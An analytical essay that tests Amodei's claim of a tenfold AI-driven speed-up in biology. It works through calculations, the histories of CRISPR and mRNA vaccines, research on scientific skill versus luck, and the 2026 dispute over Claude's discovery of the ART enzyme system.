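# Amodei's argument that AI could speed up biology tenfold by multiplying rare discoveries

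## The argument in "Machines of Loving Grace"

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) predicted that advanced artificial intelligence could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that most progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often as human scientists do now. He called this outcome the "compressed 21st century".

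Amodei studied biophysics at Princeton and then, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei*, worked at Stanford on mass spectrometry, a technique for identifying proteins by their mass. He wrote the essay in October 2024 as chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI. The company listed its shares in November 2026 (Singh, 2026, *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*). He therefore has a commercial interest in the prediction. He acknowledged that AI companies can come off as propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits. He also described the whole essay as guesswork and hoped that specialists would write a better version. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) explained that he had wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for.

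Amodei expects AI-accelerated biology to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, cure most genetic disease and most mental illness, prevent Alzheimer's, greatly improve treatment of heart disease and diabetes, give people control over their weight and fertility, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he did not reach these predictions by a rigorous method. For cancer, he cites death rates that have fallen about 2% a year for decades. If that trend continued for a century, the death rate would fall by about 87%, which fits "most cancer" but is less than the 95% reduction he also thinks possible.

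### Powerful AI, and when the clock starts

Amodei's prediction concerns a system that he says does not yet exist, which he calls "powerful AI" and summarizes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment remotely or tell people which experiments to run. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, together or on unrelated problems.

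The 5 to 10 years begin only when such a system exists. In 2024 Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as computing power grows) held for "a year or two longer". On that estimate, the period would start in 2027 or 2028 and end between 2032 and 2038. The condition that such a system must exist first is easy to overlook, and it does not appear in the words that Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quoted from Amodei's video for investors in November 2026. Because of this condition, the medical record so far can test the prediction's premises but cannot confirm or refute the prediction itself.

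### Returns to intelligence

An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low because planes are the limit. Amodei proposes applying the same idea to thinking. A task's returns to intelligence are how much faster or better it goes when more or better thinking goes into it and everything else stays the same. These returns are high for proving a theorem and low for waiting for a bacterial culture to grow.

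He names five limits on what intelligence can do:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and scientists must often run experiments in sequence because each one builds on the last.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and cleverer physicists would face much the same shortage.
- Intrinsic complexity. Three bodies moving under one another's gravity behave chaotically, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
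- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws, which for instance cap the number of transistors that work reliably on a given area of chip.

Amodei thinks biological research is limited mainly by the speed of experiments, the available data and the complexity of biology, while human constraints come in later, during clinical trials. The quality of biological data is a bigger problem than the quantity. A laboratory can measure thousands of proteins at once and still not know which cells they came from or what caused them to change. He expects most of these limits to loosen with time, though physical laws will stay fixed. For example, an AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

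Amodei takes a position between two views. Some people expect superhuman intelligence to transform the world within days, but he argues that hardware and experiments take time. Others expect it to add very little because data and social institutions already limit the speed of progress. He finds this equally implausible because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very capable people would make much faster progress.

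### The argument in steps

Amodei's case for biology runs as follows.

1. About one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most major discoveries are tools for measuring living things or for altering them precisely, so they help with a great many problems at once.
2. Major discoveries have high returns to intelligence. With many more talented and creative researchers, he thinks, the rate could rise tenfold or more.
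3. Many major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so scientists could pursue them at the same time.
4. Powerful AI would do the whole job of a biologist. It would choose the questions, design and direct the experiments and invent new methods.
5. The rate of major discoveries could therefore rise at least tenfold, and the rest of biology and medicine would mostly follow.

Amodei says people misunderstand the fourth step more than any other. Many biologists have doubted the value of AI because they picture a program that analyses data somebody else has collected and cannot produce more or better data. Amodei has in mind an AI that works more like the head of a laboratory, who seldom handles a pipette but decides what the graduate students do next. The closest example so far is an enzyme system that AI agents at Anthropic found in 2026, largely on their own. However, Bassi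 (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the company's experts did not know what the system does.

To show what he means by a major discovery, he gives seven kinds of example:

- CRISPR uses a bacterial enzyme and a short guide molecule to cut DNA at a chosen place, which lets scientists edit genes in living cells.
- Advanced microscopes show structures inside cells, with fluorescent dyes, with beams of electrons or with a fine tip that feels its way across a surface.
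- Genome sequencing and synthesis are the reading and writing of DNA.
- Optogenetics makes nerve cells sensitive to light, so that a researcher can set them off with a flash.
- mRNA vaccines carry instructions from which the body's own cells make a harmless piece of a virus, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To aim at a different virus, the designer changes the instructions.
- Cell therapies such as CAR-T take immune cells out of a patient, engineer them to attack a target such as a cancer, and put them back.
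- Conceptual insights include the germ theory of disease and the link between the immune system and cancer.

The list conveys the idea well, but it does not help check the rate of one discovery a year. Microscopy alone covers dozens of inventions, and germ theory dates from the nineteenth century. Amodei gives no count and hedges the estimate with "perhaps" and "arguably". A few lines later he credits "a few discoveries per decade" with most of the basic understanding of biology and many of the best treatments. One a year is ten a decade, while "a few" suggests three or four. He may mean a stricter class of discoveries the second time, but he does not say so.

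### What a tenfold rate adds up to

None of the sums in this part come from the essay; they are a check on it.

If one major discovery a year becomes ten, powerful AI would produce about 100 discoveries in ten years, or about 50 in five. That many discoveries must be possible without anything else having to happen first. Amodei guesses that "hundreds" are waiting to be made, which would be enough. If the starting rate is instead three a decade, his lower figure, a tenfold increase would require only 30 discoveries in ten years. The discrepancy between his estimates therefore changes how many discoveries must be available, but not the tenfold ratio.

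The progress that doesn't come from major discoveries is a bigger problem. Suppose major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as often, while everything else continues at its present speed. If the two halves simply add, each calendar year brings five years' worth of progress from major discoveries and half a year's worth from the rest, so biology moves 5.5 times as fast. If the two kinds of work have to happen in turn, a century of progress at the present pace contains 50 years of each. The 50 years of major discoveries shrink to 5 and the other 50 stay as they are, so the century's progress takes 55 years. That is about 1.8 times as fast, and even instantaneous major discoveries would only double the pace.

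Amodei wrote "more than half", so the table also gives larger shares.

| Share of progress from major discoveries | Overall speed-up if the two parts add | Overall speed-up if each must wait for the other |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 7.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 9.1 times | 5.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 10 times |

The width of Amodei's range matters here because its low end, fifty years of progress in ten, is only a fivefold speed-up. The additive case just reaches that even at a share of 50%, but the sequential case falls far short, with about 18 years of progress in ten.

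Amodei addresses this gap only by saying that "everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from" the major discoveries. If he means that better tools speed up all other work in proportion, the true share is close to 100% and the tenfold figure holds. If he means only that the other work comes afterwards, that work still takes time of its own, and the right-hand column applies.

Genome sequencing, which is on Amodei's own list, gives some reason for doubt. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to the essay from Asimov Press, recalls that the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 by 2021, a drop of more than 100,000-fold. Cheaper sequencing helped scientists identify thousands of mutations that cause disease. But understanding grew far more slowly than sequencing improved, and biologists still often cannot tell what to look for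 in the sequences, or which genes to edit to make a cell behave as they want.

Amodei could give a better answer than the one clause, because powerful AI, as he defines it, would also do the ordinary work. In the sequential case with equal halves, if major discoveries come ten times as often, ordinary biology has to go a little over three times as fast for a fivefold overall speed-up, which is much less demanding than tenfold everywhere. Whether three times is realistic depends on how much of the ordinary work is thinking, planning and writing, and how much is waiting for cells, animals and patients.

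### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei limits the speedup to tenfold, even though powerful AI could run as millions of fast copies, because experiments take time and some discoveries must come before others can begin. Making a hundred years of progress in one year would require many things to work on the first attempt, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and laboratory buildings. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because a smarter system would face the same external limits.

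Amodei is nevertheless open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he concedes may sound absurd. Over ten years, that is the same average pace as the 100 years in one that he doubts. The two positions are consistent because he treats the delay as a fixed length of time and the number of projects as almost unlimited. If a discovery takes four rounds of animal experiments at six months each, no amount of intelligence will produce it within one year. Over ten years, though, laboratories could complete five such programmes in a row, and run as many in parallel as they have room and money for.

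The larger figure of 1,000 years of progress is hard to reconcile with his other estimates. At one major discovery a year, it would take about 1,000 discoveries, and he guessed that hundreds were waiting. The rest would have to build on earlier ones, so serial dependence would again be a constraint. Somebody would also have to build enough wet labs, the laboratories that work with real cells and animals, for all those parallel projects. The tenfold speedup he claims is easier to defend.

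### Is intelligence really what limits discovery?

The argument so far assumes that better thinking would produce major discoveries faster. In support, Amodei observes that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, and that the same people often make several. He takes this as a sign of skill, because if discovery depended mainly on long searching, the successes would be spread across more people. That is reasonable, though a scientist with one famous result also finds it easier to get money, students and equipment for the next. Amodei also notes that successful projects were often small, or were afterthoughts that few people thought promising, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than funding. But a list of successes doesn't show how many small projects failed, which one would need to know to judge this.

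He also cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProteo, which designs new ones. Both did better than decades of careful physical modelling. He calls them a proof of principle from a narrow tool in a narrow domain. That seems fair, because AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, and most questions in biology have no comparable data.

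McCarty thinks the limit is instead the speed of experiments. He argues that tools such as CRISPR and mRNA vaccines ultimately come from a deeper understanding of how cells work, which biologists get from slow experiments. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, can take a week, and human cells divide about once a day. Nobody can tell whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a given plant gene without trying it. Some failures have causes that no dataset would contain. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining a project.

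If McCarty is right, ordinary biology has to come before the major discoveries, and the low numbers in the right-hand column of the table are the ones to use. But his essay also offers a partial reply, which is that experiments are slow partly because of the methods biologists use, and methods can change. The salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in 9.4 minutes, against about 20 for *E. coli*, and switching to faster organisms could take a day or two off common procedures. An inventive biologist, human or AI, could look for more improvements like this. However, better methods would not change how slowly Alzheimer's progresses in a patient, and diseases that develop over decades are among those Amodei most wants to cure.

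The two men agree that experiments are slow, but they disagree about how much of the knowledge behind the next major discovery biologists have already published without connecting it. Amodei's best evidence is that some discoveries came later than they could have. He notes that scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA that gave CRISPR its name, but took some 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes, and that the research behind mRNA vaccines went for years without much support. These delays support his argument if the necessary pieces were available all that time and nobody had put them together, but not if the years went into experiments that a cleverer scientist would also have had to do.

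## CRISPR and mRNA vaccines: could they have come sooner?

The 25-year delay Amodei sees in CRISPR's history roughly fits the dates, but in the 1980s nobody knew that CRISPR was part of bacteria's immune system. Biologists worked that out only in the early 2000s, and two of them proposed using it for gene editing in 2008. Most of the 25 years therefore passed before anyone knew what CRISPR did, so the example supports his argument only if cleverer people would have found out sooner.

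### CRISPR, from 1987 to 2013

A CRISPR region is a stretch of a microbe's DNA in which one short sequence recurs many times. The stretches between the repeats are called "spacers", and many are pieces of DNA that the microbe or its ancestors took from invading viruses. The cell makes RNA copies of the spacers, which guide a cutting enzyme to any matching DNA, so the enzyme cuts up a virus of the same kind when it next invades. In gene editing, a scientist supplies the guide, and the DNA changes as the cell repairs the cut.

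Much of what follows comes from *The Heroes of CRISPR*, by the geneticist Eric Lander (2016), which draws on published papers, interviews and journals' rejection letters. Lander was not a neutral historian, because he directed the Broad Institute, where Feng Zhang adapted CRISPR to human cells. *"Heroes of CRISPR" Disputed* (Vence, 2016) reported that the institute was in a patent fight that Lander's article did not disclose. Genotopia's *A Whig History of CRISPR* accused him of playing down Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna. *A Tool for Genome Editing* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) credited the two women with developing the method. These complaints are mostly about credit, which matters less here than the order and dates of the steps. Lander's account of Zhang's unpublished work in 2011 calls for more caution.

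| Year | Step | What had been missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A Japanese group reports the repeats in *E. coli* | |
| 2005 | Three groups trace spacers to viruses and other foreign DNA | Data, then support from journals |
| 2007 | A team of food scientists and a virus expert proves that CRISPR gives immunity | An experiment |
| 2008 | Two biologists propose using it to edit genes | An idea, which came quickly |
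| 2011 | Charpentier and colleagues report a second guide RNA | A tool |
| 2012 | Two groups program the enzyme to cut DNA at chosen places | Experiments |
| 2013 | Several groups report cutting or editing DNA in human cells | Experiments |

The Japanese group paid little attention to the repeats. A few years later, Francisco Mojica, a Spanish doctoral student, found similar ones in a salt-loving microbe and reasoned that anything shared by such distantly related organisms must do something important. By 2000 he had found them in 20 microbes. Biologists wrongly guessed that the repeats helped to regulate genes or repair DNA.

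Mojica found the answer in August 2003 by searching public databases for DNA that matched the spacers. He had tried this before and found nothing, but the databases had grown. This time a spacer from one strain of *E. coli* matched a virus that the strain was resistant to. Within a week he had gone through 4,500 spacers. Only 88 resembled any known sequence, and about two-thirds of those matched viruses or plasmids, which are small loops of DNA that pass between microbes.

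Judging by those numbers, he probably could not have done it much earlier. Even in 2003, only 2% of the spacers matched anything. With a tenth as much viral DNA in the databases, he might have found half a dozen useful matches, and those would have been easy to dismiss as coincidence. A cleverer researcher running the same search in the 1990s would probably have failed as he did.

There was another route that didn't require a large database. As *The CRISPR conundrum* recounts, microbiologists were already using spacers to tell strains of the tuberculosis bacterium apart, so they knew that close relatives could carry different ones. Somebody who wondered why could have exposed bacteria to a virus and looked for new spacers in the survivors. But there were so many theories at the time that this would have been one experiment among many, and it is hard to say how many of the first 16 years it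 might have saved.

The next delay was avoidable. The researchers had been clever enough to make the discovery, but journal editors did not see why it mattered. *Nature* rejected Mojica's paper without sending it to reviewers, three more journals turned it down, and it appeared only in February 2005. Four journals also rejected a paper by a French group that had reached the same conclusion from samples of plague bacteria.

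After that the pace picked up. Scientists at Danisco, a company that sold bacteria for making yogurt and cheese, worked with a Canadian virus expert to expose bacteria to viruses, and found that the survivors had gained spacers from those viruses. In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that CRISPR cuts DNA and not RNA, and saw at once that it might work as a programmable cutting tool in other organisms. They applied for a patent, but had too few experiments to support the application and eventually abandoned it. The idea that Amodei says took 25 years came about a year after the Danisco experiments proved that CRISPR provides immunity. Turning it into a working tool took a little over four more years.

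Part of the trouble was that one component had not yet been identified. In the simplest CRISPR systems a single protein, Cas9, does the cutting, but it needs a second RNA as well as the guide copied from the spacer. Charpentier's computer searches had picked out a suspicious region beside the CRISPR repeats, but she had no good way to investigate it. In 2007 she met Jörg Vogel, who was using a new generation of sequencing machines to list every RNA a microbe makes. They found that the unknown RNA was the third most abundant kind in the cell. They published in 2011, four years after they met, so waiting for the new machines accounts for only part of the delay.

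A biochemist might also have got round the problem without knowing about the second RNA. Virginijus Siksnys in Lithuania moved an entire CRISPR region, including the gene for that RNA, into *E. coli* and found that it still worked. In principle, somebody could have extracted a working DNA cutter from such bacteria before 2011.

Getting CRISPR to work in human cells raised problems that nobody could have solved without experiments. According to Lander, Zhang found that one version of Cas9 clumped in the wrong part of the nucleus, so he tried others until one spread out properly. Charpentier and Doudna had joined the two RNAs into a single guide, which worked in a test tube. It worked poorly in human cells until Zhang restored a piece they had left off. He submitted his paper in October 2012, 20 months after first hearing of CRISPR.

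If the first journal had accepted Mojica's paper, and several groups had then studied the simplest system from the start and used the new sequencing machines as soon as they appeared, gene editing in human cells might have arrived in about 2009 instead of January 2013. By this rough guess, better judgement could have saved about four of the nine and a half years after Mojica's search. Progress in the 16 years before that search depended much more on other people's sequencing.

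### mRNA vaccines up to 2019

Amodei attributes the delay in mRNA vaccines to a lack of support from other scientists, which is part of the explanation. *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023), the scientific background to the 2023 Nobel Prize in medicine, shows how much else was missing.

By the mid-1980s biologists could make large amounts of any mRNA in a test tube. In 1990 researchers injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles then made the protein it encoded. A few years later another group wrapped mRNA for an influenza protein in tiny bubbles of fat and gave it to mice, which produced immune cells against the protein. The basic idea of an mRNA vaccine was more than 25 years old when the COVID-19 pandemic began, but no regulator had approved one.

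Most vaccine researchers in the 1990s preferred DNA because it is more stable than mRNA. DNA vaccines did well in small animals but disappointed in people, probably because DNA has to get into the cell's nucleus, while mRNA only has to get into the cell. Any biologist in 1990 knew about this extra barrier, but it was much harder to know, without trying, whether it would matter more than mRNA's fragility. According to *mRNA-Based Personalized Cancer Vaccines*, most companies that had worked on mRNA moved their money elsewhere because stable fatty coatings cost too much to make.

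Another obstacle was inflammation. In the late 1990s Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania added synthetic mRNA to dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to invaders. The mRNA activated the cells, causing unwanted inflammation and reducing the amount of protein that cells made, though the reaction at first looked like an advantage for a vaccine. According to *Innovation in the 21st century*, the clue came from transfer RNA, another kind of RNA in cells, which contains many chemically altered building blocks and did not set off the immune system. In 2005 Karikó and Weissman showed that using altered blocks such as pseudouridine in synthetic mRNA prevented the reaction.

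This is the best evidence for Amodei in either history. Chemists had known about pseudouridine since 1951, synthetic mRNA had been available since 1984, and the test was short, since it only involved putting different RNAs on immune cells and measuring the alarm signals. Someone might well have thought of it ten years earlier. But other laboratories had discovered how immune cells recognise foreign RNA only shortly before 2005, and those discoveries helped Karikó and Weissman understand their results.

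A vaccine with altered RNA would still have needed a safe way into cells. The chemist Philip Felgner had made positively charged fats that held the negatively charged RNA and carried it into cells in a dish, but they caused side effects in living animals. Pieter Cullis's laboratory in Vancouver developed fats that are positively charged in acid, where manufacturers load the RNA, but lose their charge in the body, which makes them less toxic. Several companies then screened large numbers of these fats to find better ones. A brilliant chemist might have had Cullis's idea sooner, but companies would still have had to do the screening.

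Lack of money slowed all this. Karikó spent much of the 1990s writing grant applications and lost a faculty position because of her research, as Manila Bulletin's *Messenger RNA* (2020) reported. She also failed to raise money from investors in New York, according to WIRED's *How mRNA went from a scientific backwater to a pandemic crusher*. Progress Educational Trust's *Nobel Prize for work that led to mRNA vaccines* quotes Weissman recalling that people at meetings told him mRNA would never work. But in *Developing mRNA for therapy* (2025), Karikó says inflammation held back medical use and credits hundreds of scientists with the progress.

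These refusals are odd evidence for high returns to intelligence, because Karikó already had the idea of mRNA as a medicine and lacked funding. An AI with the same idea would still need money for mice and chemicals. AI could help if it judged proposals better than the reviewers did, or if it did enough of the work cheaply to make a small budget go further.

### Skill, luck and rival discoverers

Amodei also argues that the same few people keep making major discoveries, which suggests "skill and not random search". Zhang fits this pattern well. Before CRISPR, he had helped develop optogenetics, which is on Amodei's list, and adapted an earlier gene-editing tool for mammals. Felgner fits too, since he both made the charged fats and led the 1990 mouse experiment. But Mojica, Marraffini and several others did their most important CRISPR work near the start of their careers, without a string of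 earlier successes.

A few scientists' careers can't settle this, but Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied thousands in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They counted each paper's citations in its first ten years. Among the 2,887 physicists in their main sample, a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which makes the timing look like luck. They found the same pattern in biology and five other fields.

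They then tested whether luck and the number of papers could explain everything. If so, two scientists who published equally often would have similar records, and they don't. Scientists with one very highly cited paper also tend to have well-cited papers otherwise. The researchers therefore proposed a simple formula:

citations = *Q* × *p*

Here *p* is the project's luck, drawn anew for each project from the same distribution for every scientist, and *Q* is specific to the scientist and stays roughly constant through a career. They estimate that luck varies more than *Q* does. A scientist with a higher *Q* than five in six colleagues gets about 1.6 times as many citations per paper as a typical scientist, while a project luckier than five in six gets about 2.6 times as many as a typical project.

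Discovery therefore depends on both skill and random search, but the formula can still support Amodei's argument. There is some level of success that a typical scientist reaches with one paper in a thousand. If the formula holds at such extremes, a scientist with twice the typical *Q* would reach it about nine times as often, because a modest advantage on every project has a large effect on how often rare successes occur. Major discoveries could then come roughly ten times as often without anyone being ten times as clever. Sinatra and colleagues do not make this calculation, but the ninefold figure follows from the spread of luck they estimate.

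One reason for caution is that citations are a rough stand-in for discoveries like CRISPR. More importantly, better thinking would raise *Q* only as far as *Q* depends on thinking, and nobody knows what *Q* consists of. The researchers could not find a simple explanation for it, and they name education and the quality of a scientist's institution among the possible influences.

Near-simultaneous discoveries raise a different doubt. If rivals arrive at the same result within weeks, no single person was essential to it, and adding more clever people at that point mainly produces duplicates. Mojica's paper and the French plague group's appeared a month apart in 2005. Siksnys submitted his paper on programmable cutting in April 2012, and Charpentier and Doudna submitted theirs in June, though theirs came out first because a journal had rejected his within six days. That October, Zhang and the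 Harvard geneticist George Church submitted their papers on human cells three weeks apart.

The 2005 papers are the better evidence for this, because by 2012 the groups were reacting to one another. Church knew of Zhang's efforts and had read Charpentier and Doudna's paper. Amodei could fairly reply that even if simultaneous discoveries show that the last step had become easy, the wait before it may not have been necessary. Only a handful of groups in the world were studying CRISPR in 2008. A hundred groups might have reached each step sooner, even if some of them duplicated each other's work.

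### The ideas that failed

Both of Amodei's examples are neglected ideas that turned out to work. Reviewers in the 1990s also rejected ideas that would have led nowhere, but hardly anyone writes about those. To know how much was lost through these rejections, one would need to know how many proposals looked as promising as Karikó's at the time and what fraction of them would have succeeded. The reviewers were badly wrong if half would have succeeded, but if only one in fifty would have, funding them all would have meant paying for 49 failures for each success.

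CRISPR research also had dead ends. Attempts to turn another simple microbial system into a gene editor for mammals had failed, which was one reason experts still doubted CRISPR in September 2012. Alexander Bolotin, whose group was the third to publish in 2005, made a reasonable but wrong guess that CRISPR worked by blocking the virus's RNA. Powerful AI would help most where it could reject such ideas by reasoning, since somebody would still have to test the rest.

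### What this means for a tenfold rate

The two histories seem to show that many delays came from missing technology, which more intelligence would not have removed. Amodei has a good answer to this. He quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought that scientific progress depends on new techniques first, then new discoveries, and new ideas last. Inventing techniques also takes thought, so this ranking is less awkward than it looks for someone who expects so much from thinking. CRISPR research twice had to wait for genome sequencing, which is itself on Amodei's list of major discoveries. If AI had brought cheap sequencing forward by ten years, Mojica's search could have worked much earlier. Lander adds that the discovery of the repeats, of their function and of the second RNA all came from exploring large data sets, not from laboratory bench work. This supports Amodei's argument, because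 AI can do that kind of exploration very quickly once the data exist.

The gains would still come in order, with sequencing first and CRISPR after it. If better judgement had cut the time from Mojica's search to human gene editing from nine and a half years to five and a half, that work would have gone about 1.7 times as fast. If other discoveries sped up by the same amount, and the same share of projects succeeded, a tenfold rate of discovery would need nearly six times as many projects under way at once. Choosing better projects would lower that number, and the *Q* calculation suggests it could lower it a lot.

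The data and tools for those projects would already have to exist, as they did for CRISPR in 2003 but probably not in 1990. Those for altered mRNA may have existed for a decade before anyone tried it. Amodei guesses that the same is true of hundreds of discoveries today, but two famous successes cannot show whether he is right.

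## The enzyme system that Claude found in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found a new enzyme system by reading DNA sequences already in databases. Amodei thinks hundreds of discoveries are similarly waiting to be made. Anthropic made the connection itself in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which links to his essay and says the company's new biology group aims to find out whether general AI models can accelerate discoveries like CRISPR.

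The case is a good test of whether AI can notice something odd in a very large body of data. But nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, so the case is weak evidence about whether AI can produce major discoveries.

### How the agents searched

Claude was searching for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend against viruses, and biologists have turned some of them into laboratory tools. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they expected a language model to help. Biologists usually search large databases with programs that look for relatives of a known system and sort the results by features chosen in advance. These programs miss any unusual feature that nobody thought to list. A person reading the sequences might spot it, but the databases hold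 billions of proteins and double in size every four years.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, gives the steps.

1. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude a single brief, which was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins.
2. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 agent sessions.
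3. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases and scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside them.
4. One agent went down a side path and read the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. There it noticed a repeating pattern, which it reported seeing "by eye". After working out how many repeats there were, it looked for a match among known systems and in published papers.
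5. The agents filed 19 reports for human scientists to review, including one on this pattern.

Anthropic calls the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It occurs in "jumbo phages", unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Its three parts are the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claims only that Claude was apparently the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene.

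### What the laboratory confirmed

Anthropic's human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In data that other researchers had published on one phage, these RNAs made up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The RNAs probably have a function, since a virus would be unlikely to make so much of something useless.

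The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. The partner gene's role is also unknown. When Anthropic edited its announcement on 28 October, it still described the function as unknown.

Anthropic points out that only a handful of other known systems share ART's features, and that all of them can be programmed to do things such as cut, copy or paste DNA. That makes ART worth studying, but it is a weak reason to expect a gene editor, because other bacterial reverse transcriptases have turned out to do surprising things. Samuel Sternberg's laboratory at Columbia University found one that responds to an invading virus by making new genes, whose proteins help stop the infected cell from growing. Rodolphe Barrangou, who worked on the Danisco experiments that proved what CRISPR does, told the trade magazine GEN that the mechanism was unexpected.

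### Who found it first?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already found the pattern. His evidence is unpublished doctoral work, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Mestre also says his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies that it did, and Mestre has stopped using Claude.

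Mestre could be right about coming first even if Claude learned nothing from him. Two CRISPR groups published the same finding a month apart in 2005, and neither needed to copy the other. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it less likely that Claude was recalling somebody's description. Something in the training data could still have made an agent more inclined to look in that spot, and only Anthropic has the records that could show whether it did.

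The answer affects how well the case supports Amodei's argument. If Claude had learned of the pattern from Mestre, the search would be very weak evidence. If Claude found the pattern independently, Mestre's earlier work is a kind of blind check, because an expert had looked at the same enzymes and thought the same feature worth pursuing. But in that case AI brought the discovery forward only by however long Mestre would have taken to publish, which might have been a few months and was certainly not decades.

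### Was this the easy part?

The biologist Lucas Harrington objected in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Harrington wants AI companies to set a high bar now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

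A comparison with an earlier search supports him. In February 2025 a team led by Feng Zhang, who had adapted CRISPR to human cells, published a family of systems called TIGR, which it had also found by searching through natural diversity. According to the McGovern Institute (2025), after finding the pattern, the team showed that TIGR systems use RNA to find specific DNA sites, that scientists can reprogram them to target any sequence, and that they are much more compact than CRISPR, which makes them easier to deliver as a treatment. ART is at the stage TIGR was at before the team did any of that work.

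Harrington's distinction is less clear-cut than it sounds, though. Mojica found the first good evidence of what CRISPR does in a week-long database search, once the databases held enough viral DNA. If ART's short RNAs match something already sequenced, AI agents could find the match as quickly as they found the repeats. Otherwise, somebody will have to work out the function through lab experiments.

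Zhang was more positive about ART, calling it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery, according to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*. "Contributing" seems the right word, and it fits what Anthropic's Jonah Cool told Fortune (2026) in February, that agents would take over slow analysis so that humans could make the discoveries. By September, however, Anthropic was writing that Claude had discovered something "autonomously".

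### Can AI ask a new question?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, raised a different objection to Amodei in 2025. He argued that language models, like excellent students, answer questions well, but that great discoveries come from people who ask questions that nobody else has thought of and that often challenge what textbooks teach. On this view, a million copies of such a model would produce many good answers but few breakthroughs.

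ART is partial evidence against him. New questions usually start when someone notices something they can't explain and treats it as worth explaining, and the agent that found the repeats did this. The brief did not mention repeats, and the agent had strayed from the main task when it found them.

But this oddity was easy to recognise as important. Any model trained on biology papers has processed many accounts of how strange repeats beside an enzyme gene led to CRISPR. Mojica had no such precedent when he saw repeats in a salt-loving microbe, and he later rejected the accepted guesses about their purpose. Anthropic's scientists also made the most consequential choice themselves when they decided to look at reverse transcriptases. A better test of Wolf's claim would be whether a model can reject an accepted explanation and turn out to be right.

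Amodei's argument may not often require discoveries that overturn accepted biology. Karikó and Weissman's did not. They solved the inflammation problem in mRNA by noticing that another kind of RNA did not cause inflammation. If many major discoveries are like theirs, a model that is good at spotting what resembles a past success could still find a lot of them.

### Why experiments are now the slow part

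Anthropic hopes that searches like this one will do in hours what takes experts weeks or months. Suppose, for illustration, that the search for a system like ART normally takes two months, and finding out what it does takes another two years. Cutting the search to a day shortens the project from 26 months to just over 24, which makes it only about 8% faster.

This experimental bottleneck is much smaller in mathematics, and Zitnik (2026) explains why in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. A program can produce huge numbers of candidate solutions to a mathematical problem and check each at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and the result often answers only part of the question.

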